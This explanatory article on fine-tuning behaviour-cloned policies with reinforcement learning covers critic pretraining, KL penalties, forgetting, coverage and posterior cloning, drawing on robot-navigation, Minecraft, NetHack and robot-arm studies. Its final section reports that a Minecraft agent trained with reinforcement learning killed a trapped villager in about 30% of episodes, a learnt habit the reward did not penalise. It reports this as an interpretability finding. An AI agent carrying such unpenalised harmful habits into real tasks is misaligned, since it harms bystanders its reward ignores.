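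Setting the critic's last layer to zero makes the first updates milder. The critic then outputs zero everywhere, so advantages are positive shortly before a success and zero elsewhere. This helps only at the very start, because the critic's outputs change as soon as training begins.

Training the critic on the demonstrations would not solve the problem either. The demonstrations all end in success, so Ramrakhya and colleagues expected such a critic to predict success in situations where the clone often fails, which would make many of the clone's ordinary actions look bad. Step 3 instead trains the critic on the clone's own attempts, including the failures.

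To measure what each part of the recipe contributes, the team cloned a policy from 20,000 demonstrations, fine-tuned it in several ways, and tested each version in houses it had not trained in. Path efficiency in the table is success weighted by path length, which gives less credit when the policy succeeds by a roundabout route.

| Training | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 52.0% | 20.6% |
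| Naive fine-tuning | 53.6% | 28.6% |
| Critic trained first | 56.7% | 27.7% |
| Critic trained first, actor's rate raised gradually | 58.2% | 26.7% |
| Critic trained first, critic's rate lowered gradually | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Full recipe | 61.9% | 27.9% |

Naive fine-tuning shortened the robot's routes but barely improved its success rate. Performance dropped early in training and recovered as the critic improved. Training the critic first raised the success rate by 3.1 points, and changing the learning rates gradually added another 5.2. The gradual change probably helps because a critic trained on the frozen clone becomes outdated once the policy changes, and small initial updates give it time to adjust. The comparison may understate the benefit of the full recipe, because the team tried three learning rates for naive fine-tuning and for the version that only trained the critic first, and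 reported the best, but did not tune the full recipe's rates for this test.

In Minecraft, naive fine-tuning did much more harm. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020) describes an entry in a competition to obtain a diamond in the game. Contestants could use recorded human play but only 8 million frames of practice, about as many steps as the chair-finding robot's critic alone needed. The agent earned points for each item on the way to a diamond, with later items worth far more. The entry used IMPALA, which also has an actor and a critic but, unlike PPO, can reuse old experience. Each mean in the table below covers three training runs, and every method listed after naive fine-tuning also replays past experience.

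| Training | Mean score | Best episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 16.2 | 163 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 2.9 | 35 |
| Replay | 9.6 | 67 |
| Replay, separate critic | 15.7 | 99 |
| Replay, separate critic, advantage clipping | 27.1 | 163 |
| Replay, separate critic, CLEAR | 37.5 | 163 |
| All of these | 39.9 | 163 |

The separate critic trained alone for the first 500,000 frames. Together with replay, it brought the score back to about the clone's level but no higher. Advantage clipping, which is unrelated to PPO's clip, sets negative advantages to zero so that errors in the critic can't discourage good actions. CLEAR uses replayed experience to penalise the networks for moving away from their own earlier outputs. The gains from these last two methods came largely from preserving skills the clone already had. All scores were still far below the human average of 1,004.

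### How fine-tuning erases later skills

Scheller and colleagues found that naive fine-tuning made the agent better at obtaining early items but much worse at obtaining later ones. Most of its experience came from the early part of the game, so most updates were based on that part.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain this by dividing a task's states into those close to the start and later states that the agent can reach only through the early ones. The same network handles both, so an update that improves its behaviour near the start also changes its behaviour in the later states. If the agent never reaches those states, nothing in its experience corrects the change. Supervised fine-tuning usually avoids this problem because each batch is a random sample from the whole dataset.

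They demonstrate the effect with an agent that walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its observation o is −c on the way out and c on the way back, where c is a fixed number. The policy has two adjustable parameters, w and b:

$$P(\text{step right}) = \sigma(w\,o + b)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability: 3 becomes about 95% and −3 becomes about 5%. The agent first learns only the journey home, then has to learn the whole task.

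Forgetting can arise, for example, when c is 0.1 and both parameters start at zero. Learning to step left on the way home with 95% probability requires 0.1w + b = −3. Each gradient update changes b ten times as much as w, because w is multiplied by an observation of 0.1, so b ends up at about −2.97 and w at about −0.30. The agent then learns to step right on the way out, mainly by raising b. By the time it steps right with 95% probability there, b is about 2.9. The probability of stepping left on the way home has then fallen from 95% to 6%, unless the agent has reached that part of the task often enough to keep practising.

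If c is 1, the changes to w and b cancel on the way home and the agent keeps the skill. Wołczyk and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments, with more forgetting at smaller values of c. The agent also forgot more when the apple was farther away, because it took longer to reach the part of the task it already knew.

A clone usually has some skill at every stage, but its mistakes may keep it from reaching the later ones. Wołczyk and colleagues saw this in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. Their clone was trained on 115 billion steps of play by the hand-written program AutoAscend. It scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Plain fine-tuning with a version of PPO lowered the score, which did not recover. Adding a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the clone raised the score above 10,000. The reward was the increase in game score, so this is evidence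 about forgetting rather than about learning from a sparse reward.

The penalty's effect depends on where it applies. Wołczyk and colleagues compared two versions:

$$L_{\text{visited}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right], \qquad L_{\text{stored}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. One version measures it on states the current policy visits, and the other on B, a stored collection of states from the original training. The visited-state version gave the best overall NetHack score. The stored-state version better preserved the ability to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, because it kept training the policy on the puzzle even when the policy wasn't reaching it.

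Stored states matter more when the original policy was not trained on the start of the task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the team started with a policy trained only on later rooms. Penalising changes to the policy in the early rooms failed because it preserved poor behaviour there. Applying the penalty to stored states instead let the agent learn the early rooms and keep its skill in the later ones. Without any penalty, that skill had declined considerably by the time the agent reached the first room the policy had been trained on, after about 20 million steps, and it never fully recovered.

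A penalty for moving away from the cloned policy preserves the clone's faults as well as its skills, so it can prevent improvement if the clone is poor.

### A penalty that fades

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, faced the same problem on a much longer Minecraft task. They cloned human play from about 70,000 hours of online video, then fine-tuned the policy to make a diamond pickaxe, with rewards for the items needed along the way. The videos included players smelting iron, but the clone never completed all the steps leading up to smelting, so fine-tuning could erase any ability to smelt before it earned a reward.

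To protect such skills, the team added a KL penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}$$

The sum is zero when the policy matches the clone. In the hallway example, where the clone turns left with probability 0.8, a policy that turns left with probability 0.5 has a divergence of 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of taking one of the clone's actions approaches zero, so it strongly discourages dropping any of those actions.

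The penalty coefficient ρ started at 0.2, and the team multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration, halving it about every 1,386 iterations. Training lasted roughly 4,000 iterations, so ρ ended at about 0.027. The team reduced ρ gradually because a coefficient that stayed high would have prevented the agent from maximising its reward, while a low one failed to protect the clone's skills.

The KL penalty also replaced PPO's usual entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding a policy for spreading its probability more evenly over actions. Such exploration is harmful when a task needs long, exact sequences. Collecting one log in this version of Minecraft takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks with 99% probability at each step completes the sequence 55% of the time, but at 95% it succeeds only 5% of the time. The KL penalty encourages the policy to explore as the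 clone would, by trying things that people do.

The team trained with phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO that alternates between ordinary PPO updates and a phase that makes further passes over the data to improve the critic. During that phase, a separate KL term keeps the policy from changing much. The team initialized the critic's output weights to zero, as in the chair-finding recipe. This seemed to prevent destructive early updates.

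Without the KL penalty towards the clone, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The agent learnt to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the clone could already obtain. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the agent forgetting the skills for the next items while it was improving at these. They had cut the learning rate for this run from 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, the best of five rates they tried. At the normal rate, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. They suspect that the penalty also makes larger updates safe by limiting damage from the untrained critic. The comparison rests on one run with the penalty and one without.

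### Is the penalty necessary?

Ramrakhya and colleagues concluded that the chair-finding robot did not need a KL penalty. They tested the Minecraft team's approach in their own code, with the penalty and a zero-initialised critic but no critic-only phase. Starting from the same clone, this version reached 59.7% success, compared with 61.9% for their own recipe. Path efficiency was about the same, at 28.6% and 27.9%.

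They say they left out the penalty because it takes extra computation and because they used PPO rather than phasic policy gradient. The second reason is weak, because the penalty for moving away from the clone was added to prevent forgetting, which can also happen with PPO. It is separate from the KL term that phasic policy gradient uses in the critic's training phase.

Their test is also weak evidence about the effect of a lasting penalty. They multiplied the coefficient by 0.995 after each update, not 0.9995, so it halved every 138 updates. At 8,192 steps per update, it would have fallen below 1% of its starting value after about 7.5 million of the 300 million steps. Even this brief penalty, combined with the zero-initialised critic, did much better than naive fine-tuning, which scored 53.6%. The penalty probably helped by limiting damage in the first updates, which is also the purpose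 of the critic-only phase.

The two tasks also differ in how much the clone risks forgetting. The clone that finds its target in 52% of episodes already practises every stage of the task, from leaving the first room to stopping beside the object. The Minecraft clone almost never reached the later stages, so ordinary training could not maintain the skills they require. A lasting penalty is therefore most useful when a clone has learnt skills from the demonstrations for stages it rarely reaches by itself. Ramrakhya and colleagues did not test the penalty together with their critic-only phase, so their results do not show whether combining the two would work better.

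### Stabilising larger policies

Training the critic first is not always enough. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *FLaRe*, fine-tuned a large transformer, the kind of network used in language models, that had learnt household robot tasks by cloning. When they applied the chair-finding recipe to their own object-finding task, success was only 20.0%, compared with 55.0% for the clone without fine-tuning and 85.0% for their own method. They also used PPO with a sparse reward, and made four choices to keep training stable:

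- They used PPO instead of an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Such algorithms need less practice but are often less stable, and practice in a simulator was cheap.
- They set the learning rate ten times lower than the rate that had worked best for training from scratch on object-finding.
- They removed the entropy bonus, because it quickly distorted the cloned policy.
- They gave the actor and critic separate networks, so that the critic's updates couldn't alter features the policy relied on. Both networks started with the clone's weights, except for a new output layer on the critic.

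Reversing any one of these choices cut success on a fetching task to zero, below the cloned policy's 14.0%. However, Hu and colleagues tested an entropy bonus of 0.2, twenty times the 0.01 that the Minecraft team used for training from scratch, so a small bonus might still work.

Their findings agree with the earlier work that updates should be small and that the critic's effect on the policy should be limited. In the chair-finding recipe, the actor and critic share some layers, and the low learning rate limits how much training the critic can change them. Separate networks prevent critic training from changing the policy's layers at all, but require more memory and computation.

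### Pretraining the critic as well

The critic-only phase in step 3 can be slow, because PPO discards each batch after a few passes. In February 2026, Kernbach and colleagues proposed treating the critic's initial training as a supervised-learning problem. They run the cloned policy for a set number of steps, record the return that follows each state, and fit the critic by minimising

$$\left(V(s_t) - R_t\right)^2$$

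over that dataset. PPO then trains the actor and critic together. As in step 3, the critic learns from the clone's own behaviour. The difference is that its targets are complete, observed returns instead of values calculated partly from its own estimates.

Time limits can distort those returns, because stopping a walking robot after a fixed number of steps leaves out the rewards it would have earned by continuing. The team therefore let the episodes for the critic's dataset run past the limit until discounting made the missing rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, keeping the error below 0.01 takes 917 extra steps. They also split the actor into a part that stays frozen after cloning and a smaller part that PPO can adjust.

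The method was tested on 15 simulated robot tasks by counting the steps needed to reach a target return, including the steps used for demonstrations and critic training. The demonstrations came from trained agents that had reached 65% of the target.

| Compared with | Average reduction in steps |
|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | 86.1% |
| Cloning the actor only | 30.9% |
| Cloning, then a critic-only phase | 20.5% |

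The 86.1% covers only six of the 15 tasks, because PPO from scratch did not reach the target within a million steps in the other nine. Results also varied widely. Pretraining the critic took 65% fewer steps than the critic-only phase on a hopping robot, but 60% more on a task that involved reaching for a point. On three tasks, it was up to 9.2% worse than cloning the actor alone. Two of those involved humanoid robots, whose observations contain many more numbers than those in the other tasks, but Kernbach and colleagues say the cause remains unclear.

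Splitting the actor reduced the number of steps by 22.1% and extending the episodes reduced it by 10.4%, so pretraining the critic accounts for only part of the gains. The walking and hopping tasks give rewards throughout an episode, which makes returns easier to predict. In a sparse-reward task, the clone would need to succeed sometimes before a critic could be pretrained on its data, because a critic trained only on failures would learn to predict zero.

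Ramrakhya and colleagues reported an early drop in their chair-finding results with naive fine-tuning, but no significant drop with their full recipe. Kernbach and colleagues criticise the critic-only phase as potentially unstable, but the drop they cite is the one from naive fine-tuning.

### Keeping the demonstrations in the loss

Some methods keep training on the demonstrations during reinforcement learning. Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced one of the best known, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), for a simulated robot hand. As Ramrakhya and colleagues set it out, each update follows the gradient

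$$g = \sum_{(s,a) \sim \pi_\theta} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \text{demos}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, w_k$$

$$w_k = \lambda_0\, \lambda_1^{\,k} \max_{(s,a) \sim \pi_\theta} A(s,a)$$

The first sum makes actions more likely according to their advantages, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second makes the demonstrators' actions more likely, as in cloning. The setting λ<sub>0</sub> controls the initial strength of the cloning term, and λ<sub>1</sub>, which is below one, shrinks it with each update k. Multiplying the cloning term by the largest advantage in the current batch keeps the two sums on a similar scale.

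Because the demonstrations can cover the whole task, DAPG can keep training the agent on later stages that it can't yet reach by itself. However, this requires constant access to the recordings during training. The robot-hand experiments used 25 demonstrations per task, which fit easily in memory. The chair-finding robot's 77,000 demonstrations would take over two terabytes, and Ramrakhya and colleagues estimated that alternating between replaying them and collecting new experience would double the collection time. A KL penalty on visited states needs only a copy of the cloned policy, not the recordings.

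The extra term may not always be worth adding. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, note that in the original robot-hand experiments, cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well as DAPG on three of four tasks. Their alternative trains both the actor and the critic on demonstrations before any practice, then keeps drawing a quarter of every training batch from the demonstrations. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience collected by other policies, including human demonstrators. In their tests it moved from cloning to reinforcement learning without a drop in performance, and did better than DAPG with both dense and sparse rewards.

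### Correcting a frozen clone

Another way to prevent forgetting is to leave the clone's weights alone and learn a small correction to its actions. Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, use this approach in DICE-RL, published in March 2026. Their clone is a generative model that turns random noise z into a short sequence of robot movements. A second, smaller network adjusts the result:

$$a = \pi_{\text{clone}}(s, z) + f_\theta(s, z)$$

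Plain PPO is awkward to use with such clones. It needs the probability of each action for its ratio, but these models produce an action through a series of refinements and don't readily give its probability. A method called DPPO gets round this by treating each refinement as a separate decision. DICE-RL leaves the generative model unchanged and trains only the correction f<sub>θ</sub>, using an off-policy algorithm whose critic Q estimates the value of an action in a given state. The basic loss is

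$$-Q(s,a) + \beta\,\lVert f_\theta(s,z)\rVert^2$$

The first term favours actions that the critic estimates to have high value, and the second, weighted by β, keeps corrections small. DICE-RL drops the second term when the corrected action's estimated value is at least as high as the original's and the critic's estimate stays slightly below the observed returns. Without this limit on the estimate, the policy could drift towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. When the robot acts, the system generates several candidate movements and carries out the one with the highest estimated value.

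On a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, Sun and Song started with a clone that succeeded 45% of the time after training on 50 demonstrations. DICE-RL raised this to more than 90% in about 2,000 episodes. It also succeeded more often than DPPO, with less practice, on all four tasks in that set of experiments. The method needs little enough practice to run on physical robots, where a person has to judge each attempt and reset the equipment.

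This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that training collapsed when they replaced PPO with an off-policy algorithm. But they updated a large policy directly, whereas DICE-RL changes only a small correction and limits its size. Off-policy learning may therefore be safe enough when the clone can't change.

A frozen clone has to produce good candidate actions from the start. Sun and Song found that the best clones to fine-tune came from the middle of cloning, not the end. With further training, the clone's actions became less varied, and fewer of them were good enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

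## What must the demonstrations contain for a sparse reward to be enough?

A policy cannot learn from a sparse reward until it receives that reward. The demonstrations must therefore produce a cloned policy that sometimes completes the whole task. If they omit a necessary step, good coverage of all the others may not help.

### The odds of a first success

Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions in a row, each chosen from six, and one mistake means failure. A policy that picks the right action with probability p at every step succeeds with probability p<sup>20</sup>. The last column of the table assumes 300 million steps of practice, the same number the chair-finding robot had, which is enough for 15 million attempts.

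| Policy | Chance of each right action | Chance of success | Successes in 15 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/6 | 3 in 10<sup>16</sup> | almost certainly none |
| Weak clone | 60% | 4 in 100,000 | about 550 |
| Good clone | 90% | 12 in 100 | about 1.8 million |

The weak clone is a borderline case. A PPO batch of 8,192 steps holds about 410 attempts, so only about one batch in 67 would contain a success. But early progress compounds, so if PPO raises the chance of getting each action right from 60% to 65%, successes become five times as common.

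Minecraft has steps that are nearly this strict. Baker and colleagues estimate that a naive random policy already facing a tree has a one in 2<sup>60</sup> chance of chopping one log, or about one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Finding a chair is much less strict, because a robot that takes a wrong turn can come back. A cloned policy can succeed at it most of the time over hundreds of steps.

More practice doesn't rescue the random policy, even in principle. Most policy networks compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If P is the chance of completing the task and p<sub>j</sub> the chance of the right action at step j, the gradient of P with respect to that action's score is

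$$P\,(1 - p_j)$$

When P is 3 in 10<sup>16</sup>, this gradient is practically zero, even if measured perfectly. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) has a similar result for a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, where the gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length.

The same work proves when a small gradient is good news. For a policy π stored as a table of probabilities, with finitely many states and actions,

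$$V^* - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)} \times G$$

V* and V<sup>π</sup> are the expected returns of the best policy and of π, d*(s) and d<sup>π</sup>(s) are how often each policy visits state s, and G is the largest improvement over π estimated from the gradient at π. If π visits every state that the best policy visits, a G near zero means that π is close to the best. But if π almost never reaches one of those states, the ratio d*(s)/d<sup>π</sup>(s) is very large there, and G can be near zero even for a policy that always fails.

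### Coverage

The starting policy must have what theorists call coverage, which means that it gives every action a good solution requires a high enough probability in the situation where that action is required. The minimum probability depends on how much fine-tuning the designer can run.

A clone's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a sparse reward will be enough. A clone that is 94% accurate at each of 20 steps succeeds 29% of the time. A clone that is 99% accurate at 19 of the steps, but picks the right action only once in 10,000 tries at the other, also averages 94% and succeeds about 8 times in 100,000.

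Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that coverage limits how cheaply reinforcement learning can work. They study language models, where the policy receives a prompt x and produces a complete answer y. For the 20-step task, an answer would be the whole sequence of actions. Their measure of coverage compares the starting policy π<sub>0</sub> with π*, the best policy under a reward that includes a KL penalty for moving away from π<sub>0</sub>:

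$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

A large C means the best policy relies on an answer the starting policy hardly ever produces. When the penalty is weak, any algorithm in the paper's setting needs on the order of C samples from the model. In the 20-step task, π* would produce the correct sequence almost every time, so C is about 8 for the good clone, 27,000 for the weak one and 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> for the random policy.

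The theorem assumes that the algorithm can use the model only by drawing samples from it. It also assumes that the best policy belongs to a simple family of policies, which reweight the starting policy's answers using a fixed set of features. A robot doesn't choose its whole sequence of actions in advance or know exactly what each will do, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

The bound is on computation. Foster and colleagues point out that an algorithm can use far fewer reward evaluations if it is designed to find informative answers. PPO instead samples from its current policy, so poor coverage increases both the reward evaluations and the computation it needs.

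### One missing step

A gap in coverage limited fine-tuning in Minecraft. Baker and colleagues first fine-tuned their general clone, which was trained on the full set of videos. It learnt to chop wood, make stone tools, mine iron ore and build furnaces, but never to smelt the ore into ingots. Every later item on the way to a diamond pickaxe requires iron, so its progress ended there, with a reward of about 13 per episode.

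The milestone reward gave 4/3 for each of the first three ingots, the same as for the ore, so the reward did not cause the failure. But a reward for smelting cannot reinforce smelting in a policy that never does it. Baker and colleagues think the clone's chance of smelting was too low even when it had all the materials.

They overcame this with more cloning. They took the first five minutes of videos in which players start a new world, and trained the clone further on the resulting 3,000 hours or so. This early-game clone made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general one and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new behaviour. When they fine-tuned it with the same reward, it learnt to smelt and went on to make iron pickaxes in more than 80% of episodes, with a reward of about 25.

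It is less clear why the extra videos helped. They may have included enough smelting to make the step usable, or the agent may have reached the furnace sooner and more often. A direct test would compare how often each clone smelted when it had ore and a furnace, but Baker and colleagues don't report this. Each result also comes from only one training run.

### Who should give the demonstrations?

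Human demonstrations are expensive, so Ramrakhya and colleagues tested whether a program could replace people as the demonstrator for the chair-finding robot. One program had a complete map of each house and took the shortest path to the nearest target. A second program, without a complete map, explored as much of the house as possible until it detected the target, then went straight to it. The team collected about 12 million steps from each program and from people, who saw only the robot's camera view.

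Each clone then searched houses it had not trained in:

| Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Success after cloning | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 240,000 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Scripted exploration | 70,000 | 44.9% | 21.5% |
| People | 77,000 | 64.1% | 27.1% |

The shortest-path program is the most efficient demonstrator but produces by far the worst clone, because its actions depend on a map that the robot doesn't have. If a hall has four doors and a chair behind one of them, the program always walks through the right door. The four cases look identical to the robot, so the best it can learn from them is to choose each door a quarter of the time. Three times out of four it then enters a room with no chair, and its data doesn't show what to do next because the program never entered a wrong room. A person without a map looks inside, comes out and tries another door, so recordings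 of people show the robot how to recover.

PPO did not make up the difference, even though it lets the robot practise searching for itself. To make the test fair, the team chose clones that all succeeded in about 48% of attempts on a sample of the training houses. The shortest-path clone never did better than that, so the team used earlier versions of the other two. After PPO, success in new houses was 66.1% for the clone trained on human demonstrations, 51.3% for the one trained on scripted exploration and 43.6% for the one trained on shortest paths.

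So clones that looked equally good in training houses benefited very differently from PPO. PPO raised the shortest-path policy's success to a high level in the training houses, but much of that gain did not carry over to new ones. This is probably because a robot can do well in a familiar house by learning where things are, but has to search in a new one.

The team also tested the policies on episodes chosen to put the human demonstrations at a disadvantage. These were episodes in new houses where the clone of people had failed, including all those where the shortest-path clone had succeeded. PPO raised the shortest-path policy from 5.2% to 34.8% success on these episodes, and the policy cloned from people from zero to 57.2%. On episodes selected in a similar way to favour scripted exploration, the scripted-exploration policy ended at 43.0% and the policy cloned from people at 57.2%. Some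 of the rise from zero is bound to be chance, since the team chose episodes that one particular clone had failed, but the final lead is more convincing because the selection favoured the other policies.

The lack of a map doesn't explain why people were better than the exploration script. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that the script explores the same way whatever it is looking for, whereas a person looking for a bed heads for the bedrooms. Adding more of the script's recordings doesn't supply that knowledge, and the clone stopped improving after about 70,000 of them. For a sparse reward to be enough here, the demonstrations had to show a person searching who could see no more than the robot.

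### When the better imitator is the worse start

Designers cannot reliably choose which clone to fine-tune by picking the one that copies the demonstrations best or the one that performs best before fine-tuning.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained language models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked both how closely each model matched its training data and how well it covered them. They measure coverage as

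$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage measure is the chance that an answer drawn from the data is one the clone gives at least N times less often than the data does, so a lower value is better. As training went on, the average match kept improving, but coverage sometimes got worse. This happened because the training loss is an average, so a model can lower it by becoming slightly better at thousands of common answers while a few rare ones become almost impossible.

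Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines how well a model does at best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also prove that ordinary training tends to produce good coverage, often sooner than the loss would suggest. The loss is therefore somewhat useful, but choosing a version of a model by its loss can lead to the wrong choice.

In one Minecraft comparison, the clone that played better was a slightly worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Besides the early-game clone, Baker and colleagues trained one on 420 hours of people building houses. The house-building clone was much the better player. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the general clone and could craft stone tools. In a preliminary comparison, it also learnt faster at first under reinforcement learning, but after about 800,000 episodes the early-game clone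 overtook it and began to show signs of smelting. The final difference in reward was small, and there was only one run of each.

A clone can imitate well and still lack coverage, and one reason is too little data. Suppose the demonstrator takes a useful action 5% of the time in some situation, and the recordings include that situation 20 times. The action has a 36% chance of never appearing in them. If it is missing, a clone that matches the recordings exactly will never take it, so PPO cannot discover that it works.

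*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, December 2025) proves that a clone trained on too few demonstrations can lack a necessary action. The paper constructs two environments and a demonstrator for which this happens at least half the time. No amount of practice with that clone then shows which environment it is in. The proof is for the tabular case, where the policy is a list of probabilities, any of which can be exactly zero. A neural network rarely gives an action zero probability, but a probability of one in a billion is no more useful.

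#### Cloning with doubt

Their remedy is to make the clone less certain where it has seen little. For a situation s that appears T(s) times in the recordings, with action a following T(s,a) times, ordinary cloning and the new estimate are

$$\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)}{T(s)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a) + 1}{T(s) + A}$$

where A is the number of possible actions. The second formula averages over every way the demonstrator might behave, weighted by how well each fits the recordings. Statisticians call this weighted set of possibilities the posterior, hence the name posterior behavioural cloning.

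Suppose there are six possible actions, and a situation appears twice in the demonstrations, with the demonstrator turning left both times. Ordinary cloning gives "left" a probability of 100%, while the posterior gives it 3/8 and each of the other actions 1/8. If the demonstrator turns left all 1,000 times the situation appears, the posterior gives "left" 99.5% and each of the others 0.1%. The method mixes only a small share of the posterior into the ordinary clone, so that the added uncertainty doesn't hurt performance.

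Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also make every action possible, but it would spoil long, exact sequences of actions, as an entropy bonus would. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that uniform randomness can't in general both preserve the clone's performance and provide good coverage, while their mixture comes close to the best possible compromise.

Robots have continuous actions and almost never encounter the same situation twice, so counting doesn't work. The practical version trains a group of networks, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations, and measures how much their predictions differ. It then trains a single policy on the recorded actions plus random noise, adding more noise where the predictions differ more. The training is otherwise ordinary supervised learning, with no reward.

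The table gives success rates for a simulated robot arm. Lift, Can and Square are tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, and the last row averages 16 kitchen tasks from the Libero benchmark. For the "after" columns, the team ran 2,000 practice episodes per task and trained a critic on them. The robot's policy then proposed several actions, and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value.

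| Task | Ordinary, before | Posterior, before | Ordinary, after | Uniform noise, after | Posterior, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Libero | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

Before any practice, the two kinds of clone are about equally good, so testing them at that stage would give a designer no reason to prefer either. After practice, the gap is 27 points on Libero and between 2 and 13 points on the other tasks. On a real arm, with ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. When the task was to pick up a banana, the ordinary clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. Twenty attempts is a small sample,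 but the posterior clone improved more on both tasks.

These results are weaker evidence about PPO than they first appear. An experiment on Lift used one clone to collect the practice episodes and the other to propose actions at the end. Success was 82.7% when the ordinary clone collected the episodes and the posterior clone proposed the actions, but 29.4% when the roles were swapped. The benefit therefore came from having more actions to choose from at the end, not from better exploration. The closest test of PPO used DPPO, a PPO variant for generative policies. On Square, starting from the posterior clone roughly halved the practice needed to reach 75% success.

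### Faults that copying passes on

A policy can also learn bad habits from demonstrations. PPO can correct a habit that reduces the reward if the habit occurs during fine-tuning and the policy sometimes does something better instead.

#### Idling

In Baker and colleagues' recordings, people do nothing in 35% of frames, because they are waiting, thinking or fetching a glass of water. Early clones did nothing far more often, frequently in over 95% of frames. This is plausibly because an idle frame usually follows another idle frame, so a clone that stops for a moment is likely to stay stopped.

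Baker and colleagues removed idle frames from the training data, which increased crafting. Removing only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than removing all of them. One version of the policy, which chose each key separately, still idled even when the data contained no idle frames. If people press "forward" and "attack" together half the time and "left" and "drop" together the other half, each key is down half the time. A policy that treats the four keys as independent therefore presses none of them in one frame out of 16. The team switched to a policy that chooses most key combinations as a unit.

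PPO should be able to correct idling, because even a very idle clone acts sometimes and so can learn that acting leads to reward. How strongly PPO discourages idling depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, the value used in Minecraft, discounting removes about a quarter of the reward's value for a task that needs 200 active frames if the policy idles 35% of the time, and 98% if it idles 95% of the time. Without discounting or a time limit, idling would not reduce the return, so PPO would get no signal to remove it.

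#### Causal confusion

A clone can also learn to predict the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If each press of the brake lasts 40 frames, the light is already on in 39 of them, so a clone that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver almost perfectly. When the clone drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

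To reproduce the problem, de Haan and colleagues added a symbol showing the previous action to the screen of Atari games, and made the equivalent change in two simple control tasks. Clones given this information needed many more demonstrations or failed outright. In Pong, the clone shown the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the ordinary one but played worse. The team cites the same pattern in a driving simulation, where clones that could see the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better but travelled 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had nearly twice as many collisions.

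Their solution is to train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find which subset works, either by asking the expert about selected situations or by driving with different subsets and comparing the returns. The second method shows that reward can be used to detect the mistake, since ignoring the dashboard light leads to fewer crashes.

PPO has the same information but a harder search, because it has to change the policy one action at a time. If the clone brakes for a pedestrian one time in 50 while the light is off, PPO can reinforce that braking. If it brakes only one time in a million, the fault becomes a gap in coverage, and the car will keep crashing because PPO has too few instances of braking to reinforce.

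#### The villager and the tree

Some faults do not reduce the reward. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined the Minecraft agent after reinforcement learning had taught it to make diamond pickaxes. They placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs and kept it there with invisible barriers. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 blows.

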